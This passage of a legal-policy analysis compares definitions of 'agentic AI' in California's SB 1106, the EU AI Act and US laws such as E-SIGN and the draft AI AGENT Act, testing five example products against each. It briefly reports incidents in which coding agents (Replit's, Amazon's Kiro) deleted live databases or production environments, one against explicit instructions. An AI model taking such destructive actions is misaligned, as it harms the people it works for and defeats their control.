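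Exclusion from the Index means little. For example, the Index might leave out the shopping browser agent because it does only one kind of work, even though it acts with almost no supervision and spends its user's money.

The refund chatbot is again the hardest case to place, this time on the autonomy scale. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so here the user is the customer. For a small refund, the customer makes no further decisions, so the chatbot looks like L5. For a large one, an employee decides, but the employee isn't the user. The scale assumes that the person who asks for the work should also supervise it, but a company that puts a chatbot in front of its customers wants its own staff to supervise it.

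By these standards, a robot vacuum is an agent, but a program that pays out a company's money may not be. That does no harm in research, because Bent wanted a common vocabulary and the Index's team wanted to catalogue prominent, versatile products. But a law that used the same criteria to decide which systems it covers would exempt narrow systems no matter how much money they handled. Developers could also avoid it easily, for example by combining three tools into one to stay below the three-call minimum without changing what the software does.

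## California's SB 1106: writing "agentic AI" into law

In 2026 California's legislature considered SB 1106, a bill by Senator Christopher Cabaldon to define "agentic artificial intelligence" in state law. The bill contained two definitions within a month, and a legislative committee and an outside policy group each suggested another.

SB 1106 began as a bill to shorten the deadlines that data brokers must meet under California's Delete Act, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' April analysis, *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026). The Senate passed that version 39-0 on 19 May (FastDemocracy, *Data brokers*, 2026). Cabaldon replaced the bill's contents on 11 June, after it had moved from the Senate to the Assembly. The Senate therefore never voted on a definition of agentic AI, although the Assembly's later analysis still shows the 39-0 vote at the top.

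The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that analysis, *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), for a hearing on 1 July. The analysis quotes Cabaldon's argument that legislators who could not tell kinds of AI apart might regulate some too heavily and others too lightly. Cabaldon treated "agentic AI systems" and "AI agents" as the same thing. To illustrate the risks, the committee cited press reports that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes, against explicit instructions.

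### Three conditions joined by "and"

The June text covered "stochastic artificial intelligence" that was capable of all three of the following:

- working towards "multistep or abstract objectives" by breaking them into tasks, or delegating them, as it went along;
- carrying out actions or tasks, running code externally, using outside tools, making purchases or opening accounts that need a login;
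- "egressing the network or shell" of the system or its user, which roughly means reaching beyond the computer or network where it runs.

"Stochastic" means that chance plays a part. A language model normally calculates how probable each possible next word is and then draws one, so the same request can produce different answers. Developers can usually switch this off by making the model always take the most probable word. A company that did so with the coding agent could argue that the agent was no longer stochastic, even though it could still delete a database. The word clearly excludes only one test product, the invoice bot, which already isn't AI under California law because the state defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the bot is a script that doesn't do this.

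The shopping browser agent meets all three conditions, since it cannot buy anything without contacting a shop's website. The third condition is harder to apply to the coding agent. It leaves the network whenever it downloads a program, but a cautious company might run it on a machine with no outside connection, where it arguably isn't "capable" of leaving. The refund chatbot would fail the third condition if the payment system were on the company's own network and might meet it if an outside firm handled payments, even though it could give away the same amount of money in both cases.

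The June text also excluded any system that could respond only to direct prompts and had no network egress or shell access. This exclusion had almost no effect, because a system without that access already failed the third condition.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged the definition "neither simple nor broad". It wanted a simple definition because a company's duties and liability can depend on whether a law covers the company, and nobody should have to answer highly technical questions about a product's design to find out. The terms "stochastic" and "egressing" in the definition both raise such questions.

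### The version with "or"

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) was the only organisation to register a position on the bill. It offered its support if the definition changed, and raised three objections to the existing wording. First, "stochastic" described today's language models but not every agentic system, and enforcement agencies would have to establish how stochastic a product was before they could apply a rule to it. Second, requiring all three abilities would exempt a system that carried out tasks by itself and used outside services, only because it could not leave its network. Third, details such as network egress and purchases either left out too much or would soon be out of date.

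The first two objections are sound, and the coding agent on a sealed machine illustrates the second. The third is right about egress but weaker about purchases. The June text listed purchases as one way of meeting the second condition. Any system "controlling or executing actions or tasks" already met that condition, so mentioning purchases could not exclude any system.

CAIDP proposed three conditions of its own, any one of which would be enough for a system to qualify: planning and carrying out tasks with little or no human intervention, working towards multistep or abstract objectives, or executing actions or using outside tools on behalf of a user. Taken alone, this list is very broad. The last condition could cover the document chatbot, if answering an employee's question counts as executing an action, and even a spam filter that moves messages into a junk folder.

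But CAIDP's version also requires that the AI have "multiple coordinated AI agents", much as in the OECD's description of agentic AI. None of the five test products consists of coordinated agents, so CAIDP's version, read literally, covers none of them. It would exclude even the coding agent, although CAIDP had complained about the June text's omissions. CAIDP may have meant the phrase only as a description, but a court would have to start from the literal wording.

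The committee also sketched a definition based on the OECD's working paper. It covered systems of "one or more agents" that can break down tasks, adapt to changing conditions and carry out actions to achieve complex objectives. Because a single agent is enough, this definition includes the coding agent again. But neither the sketch nor CAIDP's version explained what an "agent" is.

### The final text

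Cabaldon supplied a different replacement definition. The committee approved the bill with this definition by 12 votes to 0 on 1 July, and it entered the text the next day. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the last version of the bill. The definition covers AI that can, by itself, split up or delegate the work towards a multistep or abstract goal, adjust its behaviour according to results without waiting for the user's instruction or consent, and "act in the world".

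The revised definition dropped the word "stochastic" and apparently treated leaving the network as one example of acting in the world, alongside running code and making purchases. The coding agent therefore qualifies even on a machine cut off from the network. But the definition still requires both planning and acting, so it excludes a system that acts without planning.

The refund chatbot acts when it pays customers, but whether it plans depends on its design. It isn't breaking a goal into tasks by itself if it always finds the order, checks the limit and pays, but it probably is if its model chooses whether to ask for a photograph, check the delivery record or offer a replacement.

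Cabaldon kept the exclusion for systems that only respond to prompts. It now had an effect because a system no longer had to operate outside its network to qualify. Suppose the refund chatbot plans its own steps but works entirely inside the company's network. It meets the main definition, but its maker could argue that it is excluded because it only responds when a customer writes.

The new exclusion was also less clear. The June text excluded a system only if it "does not have network egress or shell access capability", which plainly means it has neither. The July exclusion covered a system that "lacks network egress or shell access", which could mean that lacking either is enough. The shopping browser agent has no shell and starts only when its user asks for something, so its maker could claim to be exempt. A court would probably reject the claim because the definition names "making purchases"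 as an example of what agentic AI can do.

The list of examples ended mid-phrase, with "operating outside its own" and a full stop. The missing words were perhaps "network or shell", as in June. The unfinished phrase first appeared in the committee's analysis and was still in two sections of the bill's last version. The omission would have changed little, since the phrase was only one example among several, but nobody corrected it in the six weeks before the bill died.

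The table leaves out CAIDP's requirement of coordinated agents, to show the effect of "or" by itself.

| Product | June text: all three conditions | CAIDP's list: any one condition | July text: planning and acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice bot | No: is not AI | No: is not AI | No: is not AI |
| Document chatbot | No: plans nothing | Disputed: an answer may count as a task | No: does not act in the world |
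| Refund chatbot | Doubtful: may not plan or leave the network | Probably: pays refunds, though for the company | Disputed: may not plan, and may fall under the exclusion |
| Shopping browser agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless lacking a shell is enough to exclude it |
| Coding agent | Yes, if it can reach the internet | Yes | Yes |

### The case for a broad term

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted "agentic AI" to be an umbrella term that many later laws could use. It wanted the definition to be broad from the start, before other statutes came to depend on it. Its reasons also apply to technical standards. A definition tied to one technique goes out of date, and a broad term is easier to adjust later. A law that needs to cover less can add a narrower term such as "covered AI system".

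The committee cited California's definition of AI as evidence that this happens quickly. That definition took effect on 1 January 2025 and appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes eighteen months later. This shows that legislators reuse a definition once they have it, but not that they narrow it when they should. The committee did not report how many of the 13 sections narrow it. If legislators forget to narrow it in a later bill, a fault in the umbrella term spreads to that law too.

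California law already defines an "automated decision system" as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a simple output, such as a score, to assist or replace human judgement. This definition is so broad that the legislature had to expressly exclude spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators and databases, and such exclusions only cover products that somebody thinks of in advance.

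Businesses made a similar complaint about AB 1064, a 2025 California bill on children's use of companion chatbots. A coalition letter led by CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, said that nearly any AI tool that generates text could arguably meet the bill's definition, which would probably cover chatbots for technical support and customer service. The association's members sell such products, so it had a reason to read the definition broadly. But the definition's breadth mattered, because the bill would have prohibited companies from offering children any covered chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists AB 1064 as vetoed.

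SB 1106 was less likely to cover ordinary automation than the word "broad" suggests. Every version required AI, which excluded pure scripts. Even the committee's sketch required a system to break down tasks, adapt and act. If the maker of the invoice bot added a model that could read any layout but kept the steps scripted, the bot would be AI under California law, but it would not be agentic AI because it still would not break down tasks. CAIDP's list would probably include the bot if the requirement of coordinated agents were dropped, because it executes tasks for a user. Most of the risk of covering ordinary automation therefore came from joining the conditions with "or", which a broad, durable term does not require.

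### The duties in the bill

Both duties that depended on the definition fell on the state government. California's Office of Emergency Services already has to analyse, "as appropriate", the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. SB 1106 would have required the office's recommendations on changes in AI technology to include agentic AI.

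The second duty concerned an annual inventory of "high-risk" automated decision systems that state agencies use, buy, develop or propose. These systems assist or replace human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions on housing, jobs or credit. The committee added agentic AI to the inventory. For each system, the state's Department of Technology would have to describe the decisions the system could make or support, the alternatives, any research on how well it worked and the measures against its risks. The reporting requirement expires in 2029.

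SB 1106 also added the definition to a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, but it left that law's requirements unchanged. The bill would not have required private companies to do anything new for products that met the definition of agentic AI, which may be why it had no registered opposition in July.

A badly fitting definition would therefore have done little harm at first. If it covered too much, officials would have written some unnecessary inventory entries, which could have become tedious because the bill did not limit the entries for agentic AI to high-risk systems. An agency whose programmers used the coding agent to tidy up a website would have had to report it. If the definition covered too little, the legislature would have known less about what the state was running. For example, a state agency might use the refund chatbot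 to return overpaid fees. Small refunds probably don't have a "similarly significant effect", so the chatbot would not be a high-risk decision system, and under the July text it might not be agentic AI either. In that case, it could pay out public money without appearing in the inventory.

The definition would have caused larger problems later if other laws had adopted it as quickly as they adopted the one for AI. A law that made companies test their agentic AI, or made them liable for its mistakes, would have given the maker of the shopping browser agent a reason to argue in court about the word "lacks".

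### How the bill died

SB 1106 never reached the governor. On 5 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills, placed it on the "suspense file". Bills generally go there if the state expects them to cost at least $150,000, so that legislators can consider their combined effect on the budget (Szigeti, *Final Suspense Hearings Clear the Way for End-of-Session Action*, 2026). The committee's recommendation on 13 August was "Hold in committee" (Assembly Appropriations Committee, *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026*, 2026; California Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2026).

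This was the last chance for bills to leave the fiscal committees before the session ended on 31 August. The two houses' committees blocked about a quarter of the 854 bills on their suspense files. The California State Association of Counties' *Legislative Update* describes these bills as "effectively dead".

The Assembly Appropriations Committee gave no reason for holding the bill, so we can't tell from its decision whether members liked the definition. They may have thought the inventory too expensive. CSAC notes that many people also see the suspense file as a way for the legislature to set priorities and reduce its workload. The committee wasn't opposed to AI bills in general. At the same hearing, it held a bill on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure but advanced one to create a state commission on AI safety standards.

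### Definitions in other states

CAIDP told the California committee that SB 1106 would be the first federal or state law to define agentic AI. CAIDP wanted an amended version of the bill to pass, so it had some reason to stress the bill's novelty, but no state law that already defines the term has come to light. The claim also fits *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), in which the startup advocacy group Engine found that state legislators were concentrating on chatbots, children and high-risk uses.

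States sometimes legislate mainly to define a term. The Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1723* (2026), which went to the governor, is by its own description an act to define "artificial intelligence". The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. That would include both a browser agent that shops and a program that only recommends products, so the definition doesn't separate agents from other AI.

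California did enact another of Cabaldon's bills that mentions agents, SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), provides that "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, or robots" are not persons under the state's laws on public records, open meetings and environmental review, among others. Legislators feared that automated requests and comments would overwhelm public agencies. The law defines "artificial intelligence" in these provisions but not "autonomous agents". The omission matters little, because AI systems and robots are on the same list and none of the three was already a legal person.

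People may still use AI or autonomous agents to deal with public agencies on their own behalf, if the "volume and frequency" are reasonably consistent with ordinary human participation. The shopping browser agent could fill in a public-records request for its user, but could not send thousands. An official can apply this rule by counting the requests, without deciding whether the software is an agent.

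Another part of the law does depend on the definition of AI. It forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. A lobbyist who had a language model write 10,000 comments under invented names would break this rule. If the lobbyist instead used a simple script to fill in a template 10,000 times, they could argue that the rule didn't apply, because a script that infers nothing isn't AI under California's definition.

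## The EU AI Act: risk classification without the word "agent"

The European Union regulates AI agents without defining them. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for "AI systems" based on the uses their makers intend, and has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside most agents. In its Q&A page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission acknowledges that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people apply the term to "different kinds of artefacts", but it considers the Act's existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents".

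Calling a product an agent, or avoiding the word, therefore does not by itself change a vendor's duties under the Act. Advertising still matters, because regulators consult sales materials to establish what a product is for.

### What counts as an AI system

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) explains that the EU uses the OECD's definition of an AI system and adds tiers of risk. Under Article 3(1), which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, an AI system operates "with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Almost any program has some autonomy, and adaptation is optional, so most disputes will be about whether a system "infers".

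Recital 12, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude programs that follow fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. An expert system that contains rules may still count as AI if it derives a diagnosis from a store of medical knowledge, because recital 12 treats reasoning from encoded knowledge as a form of inference.

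The invoice bot falls outside the Act, and the other four test products fall inside because each contains a language model. California's definition of AI gives the same result for all five.

### High-risk uses

The Act's most demanding duties, such as managing risks and designing for human oversight, fall mainly on providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An organisation that uses a system under its own authority is a deployer.

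Article 6 has two routes to high-risk status, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. One covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices. The other covers specific uses in eight areas, which Annex III of the Act lists:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
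- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

The employment entry includes targeted job advertising, CV filtering and the evaluation of candidates, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

For classification under Annex III, the European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" and says that human involvement has no effect. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a tool that suggests a shortlist to a recruiter might be L1, and one that rejects applicants on its own might be L5. Both are in a high-risk category because both are for hiring. The Act requires human oversight of both, among other things, but a vendor can't avoid the category by adding an approval button.

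Article 6(3) exempts systems that play a minor role in a listed use. A provider may claim the exemption if, for example, the system performs a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a person's assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. Software that puts CVs into a common format might qualify, but software that ranks applicants probably would not, because the exemption does not cover profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate people. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) adds that a provider who relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

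Dividing a product into several agents doesn't avoid high-risk classification either. Suppose one agent extracts facts from CVs, another scores them and a third writes rejection letters. The European Commission's draft treats the three as a single system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The number of agents doesn't affect the classification, though the OECD uses it to distinguish "AI agents" from "agentic AI".

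### Duties on the underlying model

Classification by purpose works badly for a system that people can use for almost anything. *EU AI Act*, an explainer from the European think tank CFG, says that regulators noticed this problem with products such as ChatGPT and, after intense debate, decided to regulate general-purpose AI models themselves. All providers of these models have transparency duties. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, must also assess and reduce that risk.

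A model's autonomy and use of tools, which people associate with agents, can decide whether the European Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. The Act also has a voluntary code of practice for model providers, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines in detail. A provider that signs the code must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also evaluate models in ways that bring out what they can do with tools and scaffolding.

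These duties don't make up for a missing purpose. A provider could thoroughly test whether its model helps with cyberattacks and learn nothing about whether an agent built on that model ranks job applicants fairly.

### How advertising enters the classification

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "as specified in the information supplied by the provider". That information includes instructions, technical documents, and "promotional or sales materials and statements", so marketing claims can affect which duties apply.

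No category in the Act depends on the word "agent", so using it in a slogan has little effect on how a system is classified. In "AI hiring agent", "hiring" is the important word for classification. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note, advises providers to avoid promotional language about high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system.

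Broad claims are also risky. If a provider presents a product as useful across many contexts and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the product's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A company that advertises a chatbot as a "digital employee for every department" is arguably advertising it for personnel work, which includes high-risk uses. Exaggeration could therefore have serious consequences for a vendor under the Act, though it has few under most definitions of "agent" in use.

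### A script sold as an "AI hiring agent"

Suppose a company sells a program that rejects any CV that lacks a degree, three years' experience or the word "Python". A programmer wrote all three rules, and the company advertises the program as an "AI hiring agent".

The advertisement establishes the program's purpose, but purpose only matters if the program qualifies as an AI system. The European Commission checks this first and notes that not every automated decision-making system qualifies. This program infers nothing, so it probably falls outside the Act, even if it rejects thousands of good applicants. They would have to rely on other law, such as the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions, which don't depend on whether the software is AI.

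The misleading label harms the buyer. An employer might assume that the vendor of an "AI hiring agent" has carried out the risk management the Act requires of hiring systems, when the vendor had no such duty because the product contains no AI. The vendor would have to admit this if a regulator asked why it hadn't done the risk management.

A small change to the product would reverse the result. Suppose the vendor adds a language model that finds each applicant's years of experience in a CV of any layout, and leaves the three rules as they were. The product now contains an AI system for filtering CVs, so it falls within a high-risk use. The vendor could claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks by arguing that the model only reads. But if the model misreads a date, a qualified applicant loses the job, and under the European Commission's draft, the exemption does not cover components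 of a combined AI system that influences key aspects of a decision. A regulator would probably refuse the exemption here too. The change would not have made the script agentic AI under California's SB 1106, but in the EU it could move the CV filter from no duties under the Act to the strictest ones short of a ban.

### A general agent whose terms forbid hiring

Suppose a company sells an agent that can do most office work on a computer. Its terms of service forbid use in hiring. An employer gives the agent 300 job applications anyway and asks for the best ten.

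Whether the agent was high-risk when the company sold it depends on the company's other materials. If the website, the demonstrations and the contract all exclude hiring, the employer's request is probably "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. If the website shows the agent sorting CVs, the clause in the terms won't keep the agent out of the high-risk category, because the European Commission considers an exclusion alone insufficient where the seller's overall presentation "effectively provides for or promotes such uses".

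Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider's own account of an agent's purpose is enough to avoid high-risk status, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent. They welcome the draft for its "much-needed clarity". But the draft only asks sellers to describe their limits clearly and consistently, not to make the software refuse uses they have excluded. A careful seller could exclude hiring throughout its documentation and still supply an agent that ranks job applicants on request.

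The other difficulty is legal, because Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider intends, and a provider that says nothing about hiring may never have thought about it. Treating that silence as intention would make many general agents high-risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

If the agent was not high-risk at the time of sale, Article 25(1) determines who takes on the duties later. Someone other than the original provider becomes the provider by doing any of the following:

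- putting their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifying such a system so that it remains high-risk;
- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The employer seems to have done the last of these. It would then have a provider's duties, although it expected only to be a customer. A recruitment firm that set up the agent to rank candidates and sold the service under its own name would be a clearer case. It's harder to say whether a single request changes a system's "intended purpose", because the Act defines that term by the provider's own materials, and the employer hasn't altered any of them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

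A new provider needs information that only the original provider has. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under Article 25(2) as amended in 2026, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. But it owes none of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The seller in this example would probably qualify for that exception because it banned the use of its system for hiring, and the same ban helps keep it out of the high-risk category. The employer would then have duties it could hardly perform, since it cannot inspect the model, and its only safe course would be to stop using the system for hiring.

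Article 25 will matter less if the courts accept the draft's strict reading of sales materials, because more sellers will then be high-risk providers from the start. That seems better for applicants, since the seller knows how the agent works and can test it once for all its customers.

### When an agent must disclose itself

Article 50(1) applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (final version, July 2026) confirm that the requirement covers agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. The duty protects the people an agent contacts as well as the user who instructs it.

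In its guidelines, the European Commission says an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The second requirement concerns the agent's authority to act for someone, which is not part of the Act's definition of an AI system. The requirement is sensible, because a landlord who receives an offer from software needs to know who will pay the rent. But Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed they are interacting with AI, so a provider could argue that the non-binding guidelines add a duty the legislature did not enact.

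Exchanges between machines are exempt from the disclosure rule in Article 50(1) if the output isn't meant to reach a person. The shopping browser agent may not have to disclose that it is an AI when it fills in an automated checkout page, but it must do so when it writes to the shop's staff about a late parcel. A provider often can't predict which will happen, so under the guidelines it should build the agent to disclose itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Some products in the AI Agent Index present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers, which doesn't necessarily breach this rule if only software reads that identification.

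The European Commission rejects "generic references to 'assistant'" in the disclosure as ambiguous. "Agent" must be at least as ambiguous on a customer service page, where it has meant a human employee for decades. A refund chatbot that introduced itself as "your agent" would probably not comply.

Providers need not tell people they are dealing with AI if that is already obvious to a reasonably observant person, but the Commission wants this exception to cover only cases where there is almost no doubt. In its view, the exception covers code assistants sold only to professional developers and internal assistants for trained staff, but not help-desk chatbots, because customers may think a person wrote the replies. The duty doesn't apply to simple rule-based replies at all, because they aren't AI.

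| Product | AI system? | High-risk? | Disclosure under Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice bot | No: follows fixed rules | No | None |
| Document chatbot | Yes | Not unless its maker intends a listed use | Probably unnecessary if only trained staff use it |
| Refund chatbot | Yes | No: shop refunds are not a listed use | Required, to customers |
| Shopping browser agent | Yes | No: shopping is not a listed use | Required when it deals with a person |
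| Coding agent | Yes | Not if sold for programming; possibly if sold for any task | Unnecessary to a professional developer, but required if it writes to outsiders |

The refund chatbot is harder to classify under other definitions than under the Act, because the Act doesn't require anyone to decide whether it plans or whose agent it is.

### Dates and supervision

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The duties on general-purpose models already apply.

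| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure by interactive systems, and most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

So neither vendor in the hiring examples has high-risk duties yet. Some vendors may still have none in December 2027, because a system on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. That exemption suits products that are finished when they are sold, but agent vendors replace models and add tools every few months, and they will have to work out which updates count as significant.

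The omnibus also assigns supervision according to who supplies the system and its model. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the company that did, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most others. Two coding agents with the same model and abilities could therefore have different supervisors if one company built the model and the other licensed it.

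There is little guidance specific to agents. The passages on disclosure are final, but those on high-risk systems were still a draft in May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* that the European Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

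### Whether classification by purpose can cope

The Future Society, a non-profit, argued early on that the Act already covers agents in *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet. Staes-Polet had presented the analysis that April in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (2025). The analysis treats an agent as a general-purpose model with a scaffold, so the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems can both apply. It also matches measures for governing agents to particular articles of the Act.

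Oueslati has since criticized how those rules work. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) concludes that the Act applies to agents in principle but "falls short in practice". The two positions are compatible, since a law can cover a product and still impose the wrong requirements on it.

Some of their criticisms are more specific to agents than others. They object to the Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems because an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and may have no single correct answer. That is true, but it also applies to a simple program that scores housing applications. Their point about oversight applies more to agents. The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, and stopping a program that gives advice is usually enough. Stopping an agent halfway through a series of payments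 doesn't reverse the ones already made, and may leave matters worse than letting it finish.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and suppliers with separate roles. An agent's model may come from one company, its scaffold from another and its permissions from the customer. As with HubSpot's platform, none of them can see the whole system. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, focuses on agents that interact across company boundaries. Suppose an employer's agent asks a job site's agent for candidates, and that agent asks a testing company's agent for scores. The Commission's draft would treat the three agents as one system if they serve a hiring purpose together. This is simple when one company has configured all three. If the agents found each other while running, perhaps no company has put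 the combination on the market, and it is unclear who its provider would be.

A definition of "agent" would not solve that problem, because the difficulty is assigning responsibility. It would also have made little difference in the hiring examples, where the disputes concern inference and purpose. The stronger objection to the Act's approach is that an agent can do serious damage while serving a purpose that nobody thought to list. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which in December 2025 deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Writing software is not an Annex III use, so selling a coding agent for that purpose doesn't by itself make it high-risk, however much autonomy it has. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses under certain conditions, but a list of uses will still be a poor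 way to catch dangers that come from what an agent has permission to delete.

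## The agent as the user's delegate: E-SIGN, the AI AGENT Act and Amazon v. Perplexity

The EU AI Act classifies software mainly by its purpose, while some US laws and disputes depend more on whom the software acts for and who gave it permission. This definition by authority groups the five test products differently.

### "Electronic agents" and contracts

By the 1990s, companies' computers were ordering goods from one another, and lawyers were unsure whether a contract that no person had read was binding. Two laws settled the question. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted. Congress passed a federal counterpart, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), in 2000.

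E-SIGN's definition of an "electronic agent" covers computer programs and "other automated means" when "used independently" to start an action or answer an electronic record, "in whole or in part", with no individual reviewing or acting at that moment. Almost every phrase widens the definition. "Other automated means" includes tools that don't use AI, and "used independently" describes how a person uses the software, regardless of how sophisticated it is. "In part" includes software that does only some of a job unattended. Software still qualifies if a person checks its work later, because the definition considers only human involvement at the time of the action.

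All five test products qualify as electronic agents under both E-SIGN and UETA. The invoice bot copies each amount without anyone checking it at the time, and the clerk approves the batch afterwards. UETA's definition doesn't mention the time of the action, so someone could argue that the clerk's approval counts as review, but the bot still does the copying without review. The document chatbot responds to an electronic record, the employee's question. The coding agent might accept a licence agreement while installing a program. Unlike California's SB 1106, neither law requires planning.

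E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent doesn't mention permission. The Act deals with authority in a separate rule, under which a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

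This broad definition does little harm because nobody has to register, test or insure an electronic agent. If a thermostat counts as one, that has no legal consequence until it orders something. A narrow definition would have been worse. If Congress had limited the term to programs with fixed rules, a shop could have tried to disown a sale by arguing that its software had learned from data and so wasn't an electronic agent. UETA's official comments discuss the possibility that AI could let programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

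Neither law settles whether a mistaken order binds the user. Suppose the shopping browser agent buys ten kettles when its user asked for one. UETA lets people undo some of their own mistakes when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct the error. It has no matching rule for mistakes made by a person's own agent. The user would have to rely on the general law of mistake, or argue that the order wasn't attributable to them. A sharper definition of "agent" wouldn't help, since everyone would agree that the software was one.

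### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would attach many more legal consequences to the word "agent". The bill would give people a right to send software agents to large online platforms and impose duties on the agents in return.

That draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers the "custodial user agent". This is "a software-based agent that is expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The draft defines 13 terms, but not "agent" by itself. It defines "artificial intelligence" but doesn't use that term in its definition of the custodial user agent, so a simple script could qualify.

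Senator Mark Warner's office seems comfortable with counting rule-based products as agents. Its short public summary, *AI AGENT Act*, describes an AI agent as a system that can perceive its environment and act "autonomously or according to preestablished rules or objectives". The system must also make decisions with minimal human oversight in service of a defined goal. The summary would have no legal force even if the bill passed, but a company could quote it when trying to register a rule-based product.

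A custodial user agent would have to:

- protect the user's data and use it only to provide the service, never for advertising or profiling;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing foreseeable harm or departing from the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request;
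- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission.

These duties closely resemble the loyalty, obedience and care that human agents owe, and users couldn't waive them by accepting terms of service. Because software can't pay a fine, the draft also requires the provider to take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply. A "pattern or practice" of violations would count against the provider, but a single disastrous purchase might not unless the provider had also failed to take reasonable precautions.

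Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents used a platform's interface. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it complied, and would evaluate the registration within 180 days. It could also recognise independent certifiers, whose approval would create a presumption that the agent met its duties. It could cancel the registration of providers that broke the rules, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

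Platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year would have to admit registered agents "on the same terms as a user", through an interface open to outside companies. They could charge reasonable fees for heavy use and set security standards. If one refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to explain why to the FTC and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days.

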